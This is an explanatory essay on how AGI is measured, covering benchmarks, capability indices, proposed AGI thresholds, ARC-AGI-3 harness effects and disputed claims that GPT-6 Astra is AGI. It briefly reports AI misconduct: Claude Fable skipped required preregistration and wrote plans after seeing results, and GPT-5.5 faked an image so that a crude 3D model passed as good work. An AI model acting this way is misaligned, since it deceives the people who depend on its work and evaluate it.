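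A general factor can also appear for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence. A model's size or its training on popular benchmarks can raise its scores on many tests at once. The tests may overlap too, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong factor it reports partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

The title of Ilić and Gignac's paper asks whether they had found "artificial general intelligence or achievement". Psychologists similarly distinguish fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has learned. A pupil who has studied every subject will get good marks in all of them, and a model trained on much of the internet may do well across benchmarks for the same reason.

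Even a perfect general factor wouldn't show that any one model was equally good at everything. The invented scores below are out of 100.

| | Reviewing contracts | Writing code | Reading floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 45 | 4 |
| Model B | 65 | 60 | 8 |
| Model C | 80 | 75 | 12 |
| Model D | 95 | 90 | 16 |
| People | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Among the four models, every pair of columns has a correlation of exactly 1, and one factor accounts for all the variation. Model D beats people by 15 points at contracts and trails them by 64 at floor plans. Factor analysis can't detect these gaps, because step 2 measures each score against the other models and discards the average level of each test. A buyer can infer from the correlations that a model that is better at contracts will also be better at floor plans, but not whether it can read a floor plan well enough to be useful.

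### How Epoch AI puts models on one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known attempt to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's method for comparing old and new models, which have often taken different tests because benchmarks go out of date within months or years. Giving every model the same test would not always solve this. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-3 was clearly the better model.

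The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. A model far below the difficulty of a benchmark gets almost nothing, and one far above it gets almost everything.

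Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. The researchers used a computer to adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions were as close as possible to the real scores. They had to fix one benchmark as a reference point because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

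The analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through the benchmarks that many models share, much as tennis players who have never met can be compared through common opponents.

The method assumes that one number can sum up a model, which the researchers say is "of course not the case". They wanted to see how well the simplest version would work, and it worked quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers take these differences as weak evidence that the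 companies had trained for different things.

On the published index, which uses a different scale, Epoch AI has put GPT-4 at about 126 and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at 167. The rise shows that models have improved across many tests, but not how close they are to people, because all 179 rows of the original table were AI models. Researchers could add people, but a single number might describe them badly. Someone who can't do research mathematics may still read an analogue clock easily, while a scale based on AI results could rank reading the clock as harder.

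### One model, uneven abilities

Researchers call the pattern in the invented table jaggedness, meaning that a system is better than experts at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others. Early examples were mostly simple mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, argued in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that the gaps had become subtler. He had been trying out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. For his purposes, AGI meant a system as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He concluded that Fable was "almost" there and called it "Jagged AGI".

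One of his tests comes close to providing the evidence needed for premise 3. He asked Fable to turn his tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed for this. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the keys, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that ran the first time. A developer could have trained Fable on many similar programming jobs, but is unlikely to have trained it on this one.

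Other projects went less smoothly. When Mollick asked for an original piece of academic research, Fable chose a question about company registration fees, found the data and wrote the paper. He thought it was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, but it ran to 182 pages because Fable had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results. Fable did not publish its plans, and it wrote some of them after earlier results were in.

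Fable's first attempt at a website recreating W. H. Auden's famously hard literature course was accurate but dull, and its next was a childish game about ringing bells. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's complaint but found none of them on its own. In both projects, Fable's weakness was in judging the work as a whole, not in subject knowledge, and a benchmark of separate questions could easily miss it.

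These are the impressions of one experienced user who chose the tasks himself. Nobody gave the same tasks to people for comparison, and Mollick acknowledges that no human has fully checked the research paper. In the most ambitious test, Fable was to start a business and earn $20,000 a year, but Mollick stopped the test before the business could begin trading.

A much larger gap between what AI could and couldn't do appeared the same month. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread along the number line. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he published it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical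 library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that it proves the library's own version of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted, and had run it through several independent checkers.

That settles whether the proof is valid, but the certificate doesn't mention Claude, so the evidence for how much of the proof Claude found is Alpöge's own account. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he adapted an approach from a 1969 proof of a related result and found a substitute for a step that doesn't work with whole numbers. Claude then worked out crucial parts that he says he doesn't yet fully understand. As an Anthropic employee, he has an interest in making Claude look good, though he is also giving away credit for what may be the most famous result of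 his career. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" that still couldn't provide level-5 driving, in which a car drives itself anywhere a person could. He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while developers have billions of hours of driving data.

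NDTV (2026) collected some of the replies to LeCun. One was that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another was that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers. The taxis show that machines can drive, though not everywhere. The point about 17 years is fair, but it doesn't refute LeCun's argument. A teenager uses years of general experience to learn to drive with very little practice, and nobody has shown that Claude could do the same with what it learned from text.

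LeCun compared two different systems, the software in a car and the model that worked on the proof. His contrast is good evidence that the field as a whole is uneven, but weaker evidence about the range of any one model. It also matters only if AGI is defined to include physical skills, which many definitions leave out.

Some evidence suggests more even progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 6,000 tasks from American jobs and over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers to test whether AI improves in sudden jumps on a few tasks or gradually on many. They found mainly gradual, broad improvement, which makes it less likely that developers are just targeting one test after another. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, and scores can rise together while remaining far apart, as they do in the invented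 table.

### Two tests closer to real jobs

Exam-style questions leave out much of what people do at work. OpenAI tried to capture more of it with *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. One involves preparing a quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer.

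For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a human expert. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, since models have recognisable habits and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. This was slightly short of parity, because a tie counts for both sides and two equally good workers would each win or tie more than half the time.

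*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of comparisons with professionals' work and tied 14%, for a score of 74%. It lost the other 26%, so it did better than parity with those professionals across a wide range of office tasks.

By contrast, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of projects in the first results from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The index contains 240 complete projects, including product animations, architectural drawings, music and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who sold copies of work they had already done for clients. Human evaluators see the original brief and the freelancer's work, then decide whether the AI's version is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

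| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in first results | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

By July 2026 the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives 16.1%. The top scorer was Claude Fable 5, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of the improvement came from a better set-up. Agents in the first round had an hour for each project, whereas the newer ones had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent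 to criticise drafts. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 a project, not far below the $200 that freelancers had charged for the median project.

Human evaluators remain important for these figures. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.3% that human evaluators gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and someone had to open its 3D model to see that the model was crude. The automated judge was still useful for comparing systems, because it ranked them in nearly the right order. Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, which ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in June 2026, should be read with the same caution because it also uses an AI judge. It doesn't include human work in the comparison, so it can't show whether the lead over professionals has grown since February.

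### Why the two tests disagree

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, so progress between the tests can't explain the gap. A stricter standard probably explains only a little of it. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index have to consider whether a client would accept the work, which GDPval's graders don't have to do explicitly, but both groups compare the AI's work with a professional's.

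Length looks like a better explanation, since the freelance projects take people about four times as long on average, but the evidence is mixed. Brand and Burnham gave length as one reason for the low scores. It also fits a common measure of AI, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicted time horizons well. Within the freelance projects, however, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on those that had taken people longer. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

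The kind of work therefore seems to matter most. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which suit models that learned mainly from text. The Remote Labor Index leans towards visual and audio work, partly because it leaves out projects that evaluators couldn't easily judge on a web page. This excludes back-end programming, which models do well. Visual and audio projects also require professional software that models handle poorly, and the version of Linux in the tests can't run Photoshop.

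Each test thus samples a different part of computer work, and neither average describes the whole. GDPval is more relevant to a company that wants reports and spreadsheets, and the Remote Labor Index to one that commissions animation. For premise 3, the disagreement between the scores is more important than either score, because models from the same period beat professionals on one broad set of computer tasks and failed almost completely on another. Parity across 44 occupations is much broader than parity at transcription, but it still didn't predict competence at the freelance projects.

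Both tests also leave out most of the conversation that goes with a job. The model receives one set of instructions with the necessary files and hands in one result, without asking questions or dealing with a client who changes their mind. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the instructions contained less context, much of which a new office temp would have to get by asking. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people delegate more and spend longer checking the results, not that AI takes over whole occupations.

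## Proposed thresholds for AGI and how current systems score on them

In early 2026 the best models beat professionals at GDPval's office tasks but failed nearly all of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Neither benchmark has a pass mark for AGI, so the scores alone don't show whether those models had reached it. Premise 4 of the argument from parity to AGI is that general capability has a measurable level at which AGI begins. To use this premise, someone has to choose a measure and a pass mark.

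Researchers and companies have proposed several thresholds for AGI. These differ in what they measure, which people they use for comparison, and how heavily they count failure at one task against success at the others. This last choice can matter as much as the scores.

### A formula without a threshold

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a definition of intelligence meant to cover any agent, human or machine. They define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a board game, a maze or anything else that responds to an agent's actions and rewards some of them. An agent's universal intelligence is

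Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

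The formula ranks agents but sets no threshold for AGI. Nobody can compute an ordinary person's score to use as one, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out K in general. To be sure that a 50-bit program is the shortest that simulates a certain maze, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever and there is no general way to tell which. K also depends on the programming language, so two researchers using different languages could rank the same agents differently.

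Therefore, no AI model has a universal intelligence score, though researchers have built practical tests based on similar ideas. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists one such test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, in which a program generates interactive environments for agents of very different speeds and abilities.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates a system as Competent at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th, and Virtuoso at the 99th. Emerging, the level below Competent, is for systems that do about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. To count as Competent AGI, a system has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, but it may do badly on the rest.

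In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, Aguilera Briones (2026) reports that the framework placed leading language models at Emerging. On the paper's evidence, which dates from 2024 and 2025, no public system had reached Competent AGI, the level that best matches what most people had meant by "AGI".

GDPval gives a rough idea of where a newer model would stand. If a tie counts as half a win, GPT-5.2 Pro beat a professional about 67% of the time, which puts it near the 67th percentile of those professionals. By that measure, it was Competent at GDPval's tasks in February 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, even the best system in July was far below the Competent level. The framework has no fixed set of tasks, so it doesn't establish which benchmark matters more. Aguilera Briones points out that it describes what a good collection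 of tests should be like but doesn't supply one.

Whether a system meets a threshold depends on the people it is compared with as well as the tasks. Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework, also from Google DeepMind, uses adults with a secondary education, while Morris and colleagues use skilled adults. A system could match the first group at reading contracts long before it matched the lawyers in the second.

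### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues chose a list of abilities and a pass mark. The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results. The table shows the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, out of 10 for each ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
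| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Researchers were still using the 2025 figures in 2026, for instance in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. Today's models would probably score higher, at least on reasoning and vision.

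The zero for storing memories raises a problem with adding up points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system is generally intelligent if it can't keep new information between sessions. Under equal weighting, such a system can still earn 9 points for speed. Many models compensate by rereading long records of earlier conversations or searching a database, which Reynolds regards as faking the ability.

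Other ways of combining the scores penalize a single weakness much more. The minimum is the lowest of the ten scores. The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, so one zero makes the overall score zero.

| | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| All ten abilities at 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-5 as scored | 57% | 0% | 0% |
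| GPT-5 with 10% for storing memories | 58% | 49% | 10% |

With a pass mark of 90%, the system in the first row qualifies as AGI by the average but falls far short by the other two rules. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this disagreement by requiring 100%, since an average can reach 100% only if every ability does. Their choice of rule therefore doesn't affect whether a system passes, but it greatly affects how close a failing system appears to be. Reporting that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, for example, relies on the average.

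The harsh rules also have faults. In the last row, a gain of one point raises the geometric mean from 0 to 49%, so the result depends heavily on whether the zero score is accurate. The harsh rules could also misjudge some people. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953 but still scored above average on IQ tests, and few would say he had no general intelligence.

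A system's score also depends on which abilities count. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities in the psychologists' model, such as touch, smell and control of movement, because they wanted to measure intelligence that needs no body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half of its score for generality. A chatbot with no body but perfect results on every other ability would get 100% on the first scale and 50% on the second.

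### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". Like Competent AGI, this allows a system to fail at many tasks, but how much each failure matters depends on the market value of the work. If nurses' pay doubled, nursing would make up a larger share of valuable work, and a system that couldn't nurse would be further from AGI even though it hadn't changed.

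Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says the definition contains a value judgement (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Information Age, 2026). She says that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that it favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement. Aguilera Briones adds that a system can replace workers because it is cheap, even if it doesn't think as well as they do.

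OpenAI's charter defines AGI but includes no test for it, so no model has an official score. The definition doesn't specify how much supervision a system may have, how good its work must be or what it may cost. GDPval is OpenAI's closest attempt to measure this, but it covers tasks rather than whole jobs. The definition also matters less financially now that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress.

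### How ARC-AGI measures learning

Chollet argued that developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data, so in 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at a game, one after 50 rounds and the other after a million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition, even though a match between them would be about even.

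His puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, each show a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but solvers need only very basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people spend about 30 seconds on one of these puzzles and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in March 2025.

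The foundation meant both sets to resist memorisation, but it now thinks models have partly learned the format. During one test, Gemini 3 used ARC's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. Developers can also have a model invent similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on millions of them. The winner of the foundation's 2025 contest solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026, and that the best reached 91.25%.

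ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and have mostly different mechanics, so that practising on the public ones would help only a little.

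To guard against lucky wins, the designers required that a player making random moves win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts. They also checked whether a single program could solve two games and be half as long as two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were too alike.

For the human baseline, the foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game without having seen it before, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level.

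The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is therefore true by design, because it removed the games that too few people solved. A game could stay in even if eight out of ten testers failed it. Many of the games were easier than that, and six or more people solved them, but 100% is the testers' combined result rather than a typical person's score.

The score for a level depends on the number of moves. If a system takes *a* moves, and the median tester among those who completed the level took *h*, then

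score = (h / a)²,

with a limit on the extra credit for beating people. A system that needs twice as many moves as the median tester gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, because players can sometimes win the first by chance. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15.

Testers who gave up on a level do not affect *h*. Someone who finished half of the games at the median pace and completed no levels in the others would score 50%. A machine that scores 60% could therefore be well below the human baseline and still outscore many of the people who took the test.

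### When the easy tasks run out

In *ARC Prize Foundation*, Knoop and Chollet (2025) say they aim to close the gap between what is easy for people and what is easy for AI. By their criterion, AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, a test that doesn't depend on any one benchmark.

This threshold works like the minimum in the earlier table, since one kind of easy task that AI can't do is enough to show that AGI has not arrived. One advantage is that developers can't train for a test nobody has written yet. But researchers could confirm that AGI had arrived only by searching for such tasks and finding none, and they might not have searched hard enough.

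The search was still going on at the end of 2026. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces an exam of 544 elementary questions in text and images, and invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam tests whether a model answers such questions correctly every time, even when the wording changes slightly. Google says leading models improved significantly on it over the previous six months.

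ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, fits the criterion less well. According to Faisal, the new tasks will require inventing new ideas. Most people find that hard. If ordinary testers can't do the tasks either, a model's failure won't show that it still can't do something people find easy.

### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in early July and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software around a model during a test.

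With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it has written to itself between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to shorten long conversations without restarting them. The widely quoted scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. The table shows four of the six settings in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

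| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the maximum reasoning setting, the choice of harness changed Astra's score by about 36 points. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Once its earlier reasoning was retained, further reasoning hardly changed the score. The adapter runs also cost less.

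Later models show the same pattern. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score he reports, at 81.2%.

When the foundation launched the benchmark, it intended to publish official scores without any harness, because it reasoned that a future AGI wouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task. An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates its concern. A harness that researchers had developed on three of the public games raised the model's score on one other game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had apparently built part of the solution into the software, and it helped only on games that suited it.

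OpenAI's adapter is a different kind of help, because it manages memory in any long task and contains no game strategies. It also brings the test closer to the conditions of the human testers, who could remember their earlier moves and half-formed ideas without deciding what to write down. They would presumably have done worse if they had forgotten everything except their notes. The higher score therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people.

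The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since they all work under the same conditions and evaluators can read the notes. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

With the adapter at its maximum setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to need to explore more than people do, even in games it could solve, and admits that Astra's results proved this wrong.

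The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, but the count of moves measures only one kind of efficiency. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The count also leaves out everything Astra learned in training. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that developers could raise scores by training models on large numbers of invented games in the same style, and the results alone can't rule that out.

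### Whether Astra is AGI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He later said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived." Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both men had a commercial interest in the claim. The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, noted that neither had named a definition or a test.

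ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, saying that its benchmark's games, which have fixed rules and goals, don't represent the complexity of the real world. It had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing the result. It has interests on both sides, since it has announced that five AI laboratories sponsor its work on ARC-AGI-3, and its future benchmarks are useful only if there is still a gap to measure.

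On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society compared Astra's record with tests that researchers had proposed. These included Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that nobody had tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities. For the imitation game, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

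The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also warned against giving one model credit for another's work. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped check it.

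Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. He may well be right, but his objection is decisive only under the ARC Prize criterion or another rule by which one failure disqualifies a system. A colour-blind adult would fail the question about the neon sign, and nobody would take that as evidence about the person's general intelligence. Walsh's argument that ARC-AGI-3 covers just one part of intelligence is harder to answer, because the games need no language, knowledge of the world or understanding of other people.

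In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, written for *Scientific American*, Musser reports other objections from two pioneers of AGI research. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. His standard is much like Chollet's, except that it also counts what the system learned before the test. Ben Goertzel used Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. This is a stranger complaint, since matching an expert like Goertzel at his own work would satisfy several of the definitions above. He also complained that the system lacked a creative spark, which is closer to what ARC-AGI-4 will try to test.

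In the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem reports that even Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticizing AI hype, thought Astra looked "pretty impressive" and noted that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. Marcus was pleased that Astra built explicit symbolic models of the games, as he had long argued AI should. ARC Prize had found that Astra wrote its notes in a compact code of its own, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves.

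### The strongest case that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the best argument that AGI has arrived in a *Nature* comment published seven months before Astra came out. They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has those either. A physicist who speaks one language and can't read music is still generally intelligent. They see no good reason to demand stronger evidence of intelligence from a machine than people accept from one another.

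Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate, so a system can be general without being good at anything, as the first large language models were when they could barely write. A pocket calculator is the opposite, superhuman but narrow. In a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig, he declared that AGI had arrived because language models could do things that nobody had trained them to do.

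Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is a special case among narrow tasks. To predict the next word in any text, a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world, and people can then ask it for almost anything. If he is right, a system that masters this one task also acquires general intelligence, which would answer Dreyfus's objection about the monkey in the tree. Musser points out that people don't work this way, since brain damage can take away someone's language but leave them able to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

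His definition makes AGI much easier to reach than most others do. Whether AI matches people across a wide range of tasks depends on how well it does them, and the models of 2023 did many of them badly. The argument in *Nature* is stronger because it still requires competence, but no more from machines than from people.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 add to that argument. It worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people who solved them, though critics had often said that language models do well only on material like their training data. The remaining objection is that these models don't retain what they learn. The physicist who can't read music could take lessons and would remember them next month. Astra's notes with the Standard harness lasted only for the game it was playing, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A supporter could point out that Henry Molaison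 had the same difficulty. But an employer would have had to explain his job to him again every morning, and many people who ask about AGI want to know whether a machine could hold a job.

### Choosing the tasks and the people

A June 2026 paper by Aguilera Briones examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This is a simplified version of the claim that AGI has arrived, and no particular person had put it in those words. The paper tests it against five kinds of AGI definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

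Only one kind of proposed threshold could support the claim that current systems are AGI. It counts a system as AGI if it beats people on a broad enough set of tasks. "Levels of AGI" placed the systems at its Emerging level, and they did not meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition or Chollet's. Without evidence that AI was replacing workers across the economy, it was unclear whether they met OpenAI's economic definition.

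The definition that supported the claim lets the person making the claim choose both the tasks and the people used for comparison. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can get almost any answer. GPT-5, for example, scores 100% on reading, writing and mathematics but 57% across all ten abilities. The choice of people also matters, since passers-by are presumably much easier to beat than specialists on doctoral-level science questions.

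The claim refers vaguely to a "well-educated adult", a phrase Hendrycks and colleagues also use in their definition of AGI. They require a system to match that adult on all ten abilities. A reader who knows their definition could easily assume that a system had met it when it had only done well on some of the abilities.

Strict definitions involve choices too. Aguilera Briones accepts that someone could call tests of long-term memory or unusual puzzles unreasonable for a system that already does most of an educated adult's paid work. Aguilera Briones doesn't say which definition is right, but recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains if a system meets it, who checks the result and who can change the rules. The answers count against Brockman's and Huang's claims about Astra, because both had something to gain and neither named anyone to check the result.

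The paper is limited as evidence because one person chose the definitions, scored them and invented the claim, and nobody else has repeated the exercise. It is also partly out of date. The systems did not meet Chollet's definition because the best entry in the 2025 contest had solved only 24% of ARC-AGI-2, but scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 have since risen above 90%.

The table shows that the basic finding still holds for the newer systems. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, whose definition is included in the table, describes the first stage of AGI as a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which hardly requires generality.

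| Proposal | Threshold | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | None | Nobody can compute a score |
| Agüera y Arcas | Generality at any level of ability | Reached by 2023 |
| Forrester, first stage | Competence in one domain, with supervision | Reached in 2026, according to Forrester |
| "Levels of AGI", Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Not reached, on evidence up to 2025 |
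| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work | No agreed test |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% on ten abilities | 57% (GPT-5, 2025) |
| ARC Prize | No task left that is easy for people and hard for AI | Not reached, despite 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |

If people who claim that a system is AGI fix the tasks and the pass mark in advance, they can avoid the suspicion that they chose them to get the result they wanted. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage did this before Astra existed. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus referred to the list in his reply to Huang. Other researchers may think that ten tasks are too few or that eight is the wrong pass mark, but they can still check whether a system has passed.

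## Whether there is a line to cross or only a matter of degree

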